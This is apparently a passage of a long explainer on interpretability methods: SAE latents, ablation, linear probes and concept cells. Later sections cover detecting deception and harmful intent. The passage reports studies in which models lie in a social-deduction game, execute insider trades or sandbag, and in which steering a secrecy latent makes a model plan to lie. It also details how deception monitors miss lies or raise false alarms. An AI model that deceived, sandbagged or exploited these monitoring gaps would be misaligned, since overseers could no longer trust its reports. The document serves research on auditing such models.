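Ablating one of these latents lowered the *logit difference*, the logarithm of the odds of the right name against the wrong one, by 0.67 on average when the latent's name was the answer. It had almost no effect on other prompts. The normal difference is about 3.7, or odds of 40 to 1, so the ablation roughly halved the odds to 20 to 1. The model still nearly always chooses the right name at those odds.

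Munigety also ablated ten of these latents at once. The model was still right 98 percent of the time, which he takes as a sign that it has other pathways for the same information. The test doesn't show that, because the ten latents stand for ten different names and each prompt has only one right answer, so a prompt loses at most one latent for its answer. If a loss of 0.67 affects ten names out of 16, the average should fall by 0.42, and it fell by 0.39. To test for other pathways, he would have to remove several sources of information about the same name.

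The most discussed result is that ablating the more selective latents had smaller effects. Munigety measured selectivity as the ratio of a latent's average activation when its name was the answer to its average activation when its name was the giver's. This ratio had a correlation of −0.56 with the effect of ablation. The latents for "Sid" and "Eve" had the highest ratios, 322 and 165, and the smallest effects. The latents for "Jane", "Tom" and "Mary" had ratios between 9 and 19 and the largest effects.

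The exact correlation deserves little weight. With only ten latents, one this strong would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The latent with the lowest ratio, for "Dan", also had one of the smallest effects, and ranking the latents instead of using the raw ratios weakens the correlation to −0.41. Ablating the "Sid" latent lowered the logit difference by 0.34 in this test but by 0.85 in a later one with the same kind of prompt. The ratio is also a strange guide to importance, because ablation subtracts 40 whether the activations are 40 and 4, a ratio of 10, or 40 and 0.125, a ratio of 320. The data do show that high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect.

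Rewording the prompts showed more clearly that how well a latent detects a name can differ from how much it affects the output. When the prompts became "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to", the latents were nearly as active as before, and each could still perfectly distinguish prompts with its name as the answer from prompts without the name. But ablating them lowered the logit difference by only 0.42, compared with 0.89 for the original wording. After the change, the latents would still be useful for monitoring the model but much less reliable for controlling it.

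### Choosing latents by their effects

Researchers often choose which latents to intervene on by checking which activations correlate with a behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested this practice on eleven tasks, including capitals, arithmetic and antonyms. For each latent, they compared the effect of intervening on it with the effect predicted by regressing the output on its activation. For latents selected by a statistical test of importance, the estimated effect of intervening was typically only 3 to 5 percent as large as the regression predicted.

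One reason is that many activations change together. When a prompt mentions Turkey, a latent for Turkey is active along with many others that also make "Turkish" more likely. The regression attributes their combined effect to the one latent, but a push changes only that latent. In Gemma 2 9B, the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that the statistical test ranked first barely changed this, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

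Across all the tasks, the gradient correctly predicted whether a single ablation would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. The regression did so in 17 to 35 percent. It seems worse than a coin toss because the study counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The regression used activations only at the final token, and many of the latents were active only earlier in the prompt.

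Calculus guaranteed the gradient's success with very small pushes, so the more useful finding is that it also helped to choose latents for full ablation. On prompts not used for the selection, latents chosen with gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or regression weight, for every model and task. Their advantage over latents chosen by the original statistical test was less consistent and appeared in three of the four models.

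Shu and colleagues found a similar advantage using questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. After they ablated the ten most active latents, 92 percent of the answers were still exactly right, compared with 51 percent after they ablated the ten with the highest product of activation and gradient. Some of that drop may reflect general damage to the output rather than the loss of one piece of information, since either one lowers an exact-match score.

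### A truth probe and the latents behind it

A successful probe, like a selective unit, may detect information that the network doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the latent's activation. The top 200 latents in each ranking had 22 in common, which is nine times the number expected by chance but only 11% of each list.

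They then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured how much the probe's own reading changed.

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
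| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the latents closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's reading three times as much as ablating those high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. Ablating the closest latents also removed more of the activation vector's length (13.9 percent, compared with 5.7 percent), so a larger disturbance can't explain why ablating those on both lists flipped more answers. All the outputs were still valid answers.

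The random latents are a weaker control. If about a hundred of the 16,384 latents are active on a token, a random set of 16 contains an active one only about 10 percent of the time, so removing the set usually changes nothing. Its tiny effect on the probe also suggests this. The latents closest to the probe are a better control because they were active and still had a smaller effect on the answers.

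The top row of the table qualifies the paper's title. Its latents were also selected using the probe, but by their activations as well as their directions. A latent's contribution to a probe is its activation multiplied by how well its direction matches the probe's, so a well-matched latent that is rarely active contributes little. Removing the probe's whole direction also flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the model did use the information that the probe decoded. The experiment shows that reading a probe's weights is a poor way to find the latents responsible.

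Activation may also explain why the highest-gradient latents did badly here, although gradients worked well for Guo and Shu. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by gradient alone. The other two studies also accounted for the size of the change in activation, so a latent with a high gradient but no activation got no credit, because ablating it would have no effect.

The difference between the sets was smaller when the researchers chose the latents using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Latents high on both lists then flipped 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for latents high only on the probe's list. The result is also limited as evidence about honesty, because ablation made the model say "False" more often, not tell the truth more often. In one test of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way.

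The share of flipped answers rose to 31 percent when 96 shared latents were ablated, then fell to 10 percent with 126, because the extra latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Testing only the largest set would have greatly underestimated the effect of the first 96.

### Common latents and rare ones

A unit that is active more often has more chances to affect the output, but it may have less effect each time. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared how often latents are active with their estimated influence in 20 SAEs of four types. They estimated a latent's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient and averaging the size of the result over many texts.

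In three of the four types, rarer latents were more likely to be influential, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In TopK SAEs, the correlation was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute the positive correlation to the rule that keeps only the $k$ highest scores, which ties how often a latent is active to how strongly it activates. Over all 20 SAEs, the correlation was 0.24, far below the 0.70 they had predicted before the experiment. How often a latent is active is therefore not a general guide to its importance, and the direction of the relationship can depend on the type of SAE.

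They also compared SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2 2B. As the number of latents grew from about 16,000 to a million, the number that were active at least occasionally grew by a factor of 15.6, but the number whose influence exceeded a fixed cutoff grew by a factor of only 4.35. This suggests that larger SAEs mostly add latents that describe the activations in more detail but have little effect on the output, though the result depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff one-tenth as high, the number of influential latents grew by a factor of 21, faster than the number of active ones.

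The influence score is only an estimate. Its ranking of latents correlated well with exact patching (0.84), but much less with the effects of setting latents to zero (0.36) or to their average (0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero). Removing a latent with a high score may therefore have little effect, so the results for the four SAE types need to be confirmed with real ablations.

### Concept cells and the meaning of "she"

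In the human brain, the evidence about use is mostly indirect. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues, 2024) reports the reading experiment in which concept cells became active again at pronouns. A patient might read "Shrek and Fiona were having dinner. He poured out some wine." A cell that responded to Shrek fired at his name and again at "he". It did not fire at "he" when the sentence was about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The published dataset contains 307 units from 49 sessions.

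After each passage, the patients answered a question about who had performed the action. Self told Neuroscience News that the activity of individual concept cells predicted whether the answer would be correct. We would expect this if patients use these cells to work out whom a pronoun refers to. But lapses in concentration could also produce this result, by making a patient both fail to link the pronoun to the person and answer wrongly, even if the cell has no part in choosing the answer.

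The researchers also used sentences with two people of the same sex, so that "she" could mean either. Patients tended to choose the person whose name had evoked more activity in the hippocampus at the start of the sentence. This is somewhat better evidence, because the activity came before the choice and the text didn't favour either person. But as Self acknowledges, a patient who already preferred one of the two might both respond more strongly to her name and choose her.

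To settle the question, researchers would have to activate or silence the cells as the pronoun appears. Silencing one cell would probably not be enough, since Waydo and colleagues estimated that a typical picture activates millions of neurons in the medial temporal lobe. Even if the population were essential, a patient could understand the sentence without the recorded cell.

Interventions in people usually affect whole regions. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories, but performed about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. His memory loss is causal evidence that the region matters for memory of events. His performance on the other tests suggests that people can keep much of their general knowledge without the region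 where researchers find concept cells. His case can't show what any particular cell contributes, because the surgery removed many kinds of cell at once.

### Features of the activations or of the model

Some interpretability researchers object more generally that SAEs and similar methods find *features of the activations*, which are patterns that describe the activations compactly. The aim is to find *features of the model*, which are the quantities its later layers use, and the two may differ.

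Suppose a model processes blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. It represents colour and shape by separate directions, and later layers read each direction independently. An SAE with one latent for each colour and each shape needs two active latents per object. An SAE with one latent for each combination needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it, for the same reason that it favoured a "short" latent that absorbed "starts with S". The resulting SAE has a latent for blue squares, although no later layer treats blue squares as a unit.

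Another example is a layer that computes $x^2$ from a number $x$ using ten ReLU neurons. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations, which approximates $x^2$. But as $x$ varies, the activations trace a bent line through the ten-dimensional space. An SAE would probably learn latents for different segments of that line. Each would have coherent top examples, such as values of $x$ between 2 and 3, but none would correspond to $x^2$. Also, if two inputs are always related in the data, the activations will contain that relationship even if the model treats the inputs as independent.

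Testing the latents with interventions rules out those in directions that the model ignores, but it doesn't always show whether a latent matches one of the model's features. Suppose a researcher steers the blue-square latent. This pushes the activations towards both blue and square, so the model describes things as blue and square, as the label predicts. Ablating the latent damages the model's answers about blue squares but not those about blue circles. The latent passes both tests even though the model has no blue-square feature. To discover this, the researcher would have to change colour alone, for example by pushing from the blue direction towards the red one, and find that the same push works for squares and circles.

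Another reply is to give the method more information about the model. Researchers can train an SAE to preserve the model's output as well as its activations, or train a *transcoder*, a network that learns to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input. They can also try to break the model's weights into parts without starting from activations. But weights alone don't reveal what a feature is about. A researcher could know exactly how a network separates A from B and still have to look at the inputs to find out what A and B are.

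The objection matters less for a monitor, since a blue-square latent detects blue squares whether or not later layers treat them as a unit. But the signal may come from a regularity in the data that the model doesn't use, and then the monitor may fail when the data change even though the model behaves as before. The objection matters much more to someone who wants to explain or change the model's behaviour, because they need the quantities that the later layers use.

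## Applying the tests to deception and harmful intent

An auditor wants to know whether a language model deceives its users. In an SAE for the model, the auditor finds a latent labelled "deception" that doesn't activate on any answer in a test. How reassuring this is depends on how often the latent activates when the model does deceive, which neither the label nor the examples that activate it most strongly can show.

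### What a silent latent is worth

Suppose earlier tests found that the latent fires on 20 percent of deceptive answers and 1 percent of honest ones. The 20 percent is its sensitivity. The 1 percent is its *false-alarm rate*, the share of inputs without X on which a unit fires. Before looking at the latent, the auditor expects 10 percent of the answers to be deceptive. If the latent fires on an answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer is deceptive:

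$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 69\%$$

If the latent is silent, the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

So firing is strong evidence of deception, but the absence of firing lowers the probability only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 answers and repeats the calculation for an auditor who expects only 1 percent of answers to be deceptive.

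| | 10% deceptive | 1% deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires, answer deceptive | 200 | 20 |
| Latent fires, answer honest | 90 | 99 |
| Chance of deception when it fires | 69% | 17% |
| Latent silent, answer deceptive | 800 | 80 |
| Latent silent, answer honest | 8,910 | 9,801 |
| Chance of deception when it is silent | 8.2% | 0.8% |

In the second column, five out of six alarms are false because honest answers greatly outnumber deceptive ones. The 0.8 percent chance of deception is only slightly below the auditor's estimate of 1 percent before looking at the latent.

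Whatever the prior, the latent's failure to fire multiplies the odds of deception by $0.8/0.99$, or 0.81. Eliminating false alarms would lower this factor only to 0.8. Higher sensitivity would lower it further, but the latent would have to fire on about 90 percent of deceptive answers for its silence to cut the odds to a tenth.

Testing more answers may not help either, because a latent's misses often have something in common, as when the latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short". If misses were independent, a latent with an 80 percent chance of missing each deceptive answer would miss 20 in a row only about 1 percent of the time. But a latent that responds to fraud in news stories may miss every false statement a model makes about its own work, and then 20 answers without activation are no more informative than one.

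### Latents about lying in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that could matter for safety. They include latents for backdoors in code, scam emails, biological weapons, sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, and "treacherous turns", in which someone betrays others after gaining an advantage. The top examples for treacherous turns include a company that shows advertisements once it dominates its market and a prosecutor who might break a promise after a confession.

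These are texts about other people's deception. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A model trained on many stories of betrayal should have latents for betrayal even if it never deceives anyone. Such a latent may also fire when the model honestly explains how a fraud works, so its false-alarm rate will depend heavily on the subject of the conversation.

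The same caution applies when the model talks about itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated latents for robots, ghosts and AI that threatens humanity. Templeton and colleagues point out that these activations don't imply malicious goals, since the model might use a latent for harmful AI to explain that its training made it harmless.

Steering gave better evidence of a link to behaviour. With the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed activation, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although its architecture makes this impossible. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When the researchers set that latent to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising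 a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

The forgetting example comes from one simple prompt, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often the conflict latent is active during other false statements. Templeton and colleagues say they haven't shown that any of these latents is useful for safety, and that the more interesting question is when the latents activate.

They also note that their latents for bias often activate most strongly on openly hateful text, while weaker activations can correspond to subtler discrimination. If latents for deception follow the same pattern, an auditor who sets a high threshold would catch crude lies but miss the careful ones they most need to find.

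### Deception latents during a game of lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested labelled latents while models made false statements. The study adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model receives a made-up record of the first five rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader, who wins if the others elect it president. In round six, the other players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

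The researchers then looked at a public SAE for Gemma 2. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples. Of the latents they expected to be active, only one, for secrecy, was reliably active.

They also steered more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game in which the factions were snails and slugs. Turning deception-related latents all the way down did not stop the model from falsely claiming to be a snail. The method itself could work, since turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

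There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Raising a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced confessions that read like public apologies. Raising a latent labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

The steering results are weaker evidence against the labels than they appear. If the Llama latents were as inactive during the lies as the Gemma ones, turning them down removed nothing. Turning up a correctly labeled deception latent should produce a lie, which the model was going to tell anyway. A better test is to turn up a latent on a prompt that normally gets an honest answer, and the one latent that passed this test behaved roughly as its label suggests.

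In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. They ignored the labels and used the activations of about 65,000 latents together. They plotted the responses with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The responses that executed the trade fell into different clusters from the refusals. The same happened with SAEs for two sizes of Llama.

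This is evidence that the latents, taken together, carry information about the response, but not that they detect deception. The experiment compared trades with refusals, and executing an illegal trade isn't a lie. The latents that best separated the two groups had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains quantities and trading terms, so these latents could separate the groups by topic and format alone. DeLeeuw and colleagues also judged the separation mainly from plots, which don't give an error rate on new responses.

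The study's samples were also small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model in the game, and some records were lost when a hosting service closed. DeLeeuw and colleagues prompted the models to play "ruthlessly to win" in a game where players expect one another to lie, so they don't claim that the models would deceive spontaneously. The inactive latents are a good reason to test labels before relying on them, but the study doesn't report the sensitivity and false-alarm rate needed for the auditor's calculation.

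### Probes for harmful intent

Harmful intent in a user's request is easier to label than deception. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAE latents and linear probes detect it in Gemma 2 9B. Their training data included harmful requests, ordinary requests, jailbreaks (instructions designed to get around a model's refusals), and harmless tasks about harmful text, such as counting its words. They tested the detectors on another 3,850 prompts, which covered different datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

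Each detector's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new prompts.

A single SAE latent did much worse than the probe and couldn't even fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of that gap.

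The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. The AUROC of these probes was lower than that of probes trained on the original activations, by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new prompts. An auditor who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the SAE had lost almost nothing important.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would capture the concept and ignore accidental patterns, while a probe with access to everything might learn those patterns. Their possible explanations are that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, that the SAE may lack some of the relevant directions, or that latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They also note that an Anthropic team found latents slightly better at detecting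 misuse of biology when it used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

A detector with an AUROC close to 1 can still miss many cases at the threshold an auditor would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive records when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the threshold allowed them on 1 percent.

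Those last two figures are close to the rates for the auditor's latent, so silence would again lower a 10 percent prior only to about 8 percent. Silence could be even weaker evidence than that, because the false-alarm rate is per turn and the detection rate is per record. If one alarm is enough to flag a record and false alarms are independent across turns, an honest record of 20 turns would be flagged 18 percent of the time, almost as often as a deceptive one.

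The probes in *AgentDecept* also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records produced by another model, Gemini. These probes can work as a monitor, but they don't show what Gemini represented when it falsified something.

### Lies the detector has not seen

Researchers often train deception detectors on lies that they wrote or told a model to tell. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues instead collected mostly lies that models produced themselves under pressure. They asked each question neutrally to record the model's answer, then asked it again in a setting that gave the model a reason to answer differently, such as representing a drug company after a product recall. If the two answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with access to the correct answer. This review changed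 about 25 percent of the labels, which shows how hard it is to tell a lie from confusion.

The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether a response was a lie. For the types of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. For other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than without the training. Detectors trained on other lies almost entirely missed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability worked on deliberately bad chess, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

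A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without any training when asked whether the transcript contained a lie. This supports trying the simplest method first. However, some of the transcripts included instructions to lie, which any careful reader would notice, and the method may fail when the text gives no clue.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, and so can't learn to report that cause. Some of the "lies" may be reflexes, or the result of a role that changed what the model treated as true. Their detectors answer a question in words, and the researchers leave open whether methods that read activations generalise better.

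A probe that detects deception well may be a poor tool for preventing it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on pairs of identical statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Probes could score well on new pairs of the same kind by detecting something that merely accompanied deception in the training data, so Bajwa and Poesio based their conclusions on two other datasets. The first had 54 examples, in which honest and deceptive answers again had identical wording and only the context differed. The second had 742 role-play examples in which the answers themselves differed. Probes fitted to separate honest from deceptive examples were the best at detecting deception, but the difference between the two groups' average activations was better for steering.

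Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play examples and tested it on three other datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset. Probes trained directly on each of these datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the first probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over.

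To look for a better direction, they divided the role-play activations into principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. With some labelled examples from a new dataset, they could choose 8 to 15 components on which the role-play probe did nearly as well as a probe trained on that dataset. The components that the original probe relied on most were generally the wrong ones to choose.

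*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer. A probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a mean AUROC of 1.000, even when the prompts were matched for length. Probes also transferred between model families and between role-play and a bluffing game, but in both formats the prompt called for the lie. These results show that a probe need not depend on particular words, but they don't show whether it would detect a lie that nobody requested.

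Unfamiliar data can also cause false alarms. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes to select responses for closer checking while preparing a model's training data. They set each probe's threshold to catch a chosen share of deceptive responses, from 60 to 99 percent. When a probe was trained on data unlike the data it was used to check, the false-alarm rate could rise to impractical levels, at which even an alarm would be weak evidence of deception.

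Part of the difficulty is defining the concept being tested. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that many "deception" probes are really lie detectors because of the data they were trained on. A model can deceive someone with true statements by leaving out an important fact, and there is no reason to expect a detector for false statements to respond to that.

### A harmful request and a safe answer

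A detector can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The model refused. A probe for harmful requests gave the prompt a score of 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe responses gave it 0.069. Both were right, but an auditor who used the first probe to measure the model's behaviour would have counted a safe refusal as an unsafe response.

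Li and colleagues compared probes with models that act as safety judges. For harmful requests, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.98, which was 0.018 above the best judge. For unsafe behaviour, they reached about 0.83, which was 0.010 below the best judge. The same probes seemed to have an advantage of about 0.4 over a simple search for refusal phrases, so the choice of comparison mattered more than the small differences between probes and judges.

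The prompts in these tests contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. A new study corrected both problems and trained probes directly on whether responses were safe. A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before Llama had written anything, predicted the safety of the response with an AUROC of 0.983. It still reached 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so it was not merely recognising which requests were harmful. On three other models, the AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938. Judge models assigned the labels, so any systematic errors in their judgments would carry over to the probe and its score.

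A probe can therefore predict behaviour, but it needs labels for behaviour and a test that rules out shortcuts. In one scenario where Llama took on different personas, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995, so a probe that scored 0.99 there might have learned only length.

The success of *Rift* across languages does not extend to every detector. When Li and colleagues mixed languages within a request, their probes scored close to chance, and adding ten languages to the training data did not help. Detecting a lie in Russian and detecting a harmful request that switches between languages are different tasks, so an audit has to test both.

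### Finding what nobody labelled

Latents can also point to problems that nobody has thought to build a probe for. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted the conflict latent in the forgetting example. They found it by looking at which latents were active before the false answer. Its label gave them the idea for an experiment that changed the model's answer.

Latents also helped Smith and colleagues correct their own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked and found that only the harmless examples contained questions. The linear probe would presumably have learned this shortcut too, and they think they might not have noticed it with probes alone. They cleaned the data before making the comparison, so some of the probe's success is due to the SAE. But other researchers have found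 similar shortcuts by reading a probe's top examples, so an SAE isn't the only way to find them.

Latents may have a further advantage when only a few examples are available. Templeton and colleagues built probe directions from the same few prompts they had used to find certain latents. They could not interpret any of these directions from the examples that activated them most strongly, and most did not steer the model as expected. This comparison is limited, since a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples should do much better.

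The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that the DeepMind experiment didn't test whether SAEs represent concepts well, because even a perfect SAE might not give a classifier restricted to a few latents any advantage on new data. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it still counts against SAEs if linear probes succeed and latents don't. Both points are reasonable. The experiment is good evidence about which detector to use for harmful intent, but weaker evidence about what SAEs can reveal.

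Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where labelled data can't isolate the problem. A model might tell people what it represents as true, or what it expects them to believe. If the two agree on every example that people can check, no labels can separate them, and a probe could learn either one. Someone who understands the model's internal features might be able to tell which one the probe uses. Marks acknowledges that a simpler method also did well on a task he had used to demonstrate this kind of approach, so the approach's practical value is still uncertain.

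Yoo and Skapars' results suggest a way to combine the two methods. They gave a language model the eight highest and eight lowest examples for each principal component and asked it to rate how well the contrast between them would generalise. Using only the 19 best-rated components, and no data from the new datasets, they raised the AUROC on one insider-trading set from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. So the strongest responses in each direction helped to choose a better detector, but the researchers still needed labelled lies to train it and to find out where it failed.

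### What an audit report should state

A statement such as "the deception latent did not activate" leaves out most of what a reader needs. The table shows a better report. Its figures are invented, but the latent has the same average rates as the one in the auditor's calculation.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 400 English lies told under pressure, 100 each of four kinds: invented results, false claims of inability, hidden mistakes and false agreement; 2,000 honest answers, 500 of them about deception |
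| Sensitivity | 35%, 30%, 15% and 0% for the four kinds; 20% overall |
| False-alarm rate, per answer | 3% on honest answers about deception, 0.3% on the others; 1% overall |
| What silence was worth | Lowers a 10% prior to about 8% for an even mixture of the four kinds; no reduction for false agreement |

The description of the inputs should include the definition of deception, who applied it, and how often they disagreed. It should also specify whether the researchers wrote the lies, told the model to produce them, or only gave it a reason to lie, because a latent or probe that works on one kind of lie may not work on another. None of the test inputs should come from the data used to find the latent or train the probe.

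The auditor should report sensitivity separately for each kind of lie, because an average can hide a complete failure. In the example, the latent missed all 100 cases of false agreement, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it catches fewer than about 3 percent of such cases. The auditor should also fix the threshold before the test and report the sensitivity at that threshold alongside any AUROC.

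The honest answers should resemble the model's answers in real use and include some that discuss lies, crime and secrecy. Otherwise, a latent that responds to the subject of deception will appear to detect deception itself. If the monitor will classify whole conversations, the auditor should measure false alarms per conversation.

When the latent does not activate, the report should give the probability of deception before and after accounting for that result, so that a reader who starts from a different prior can redo the calculation. It should also give the same figures for a linear probe and for a model that reads the transcript, on the same inputs. If the auditor has no deceptive answers to test on, the sensitivity is unknown, and the report should state that the latent's inactivity is not evidence of honesty.
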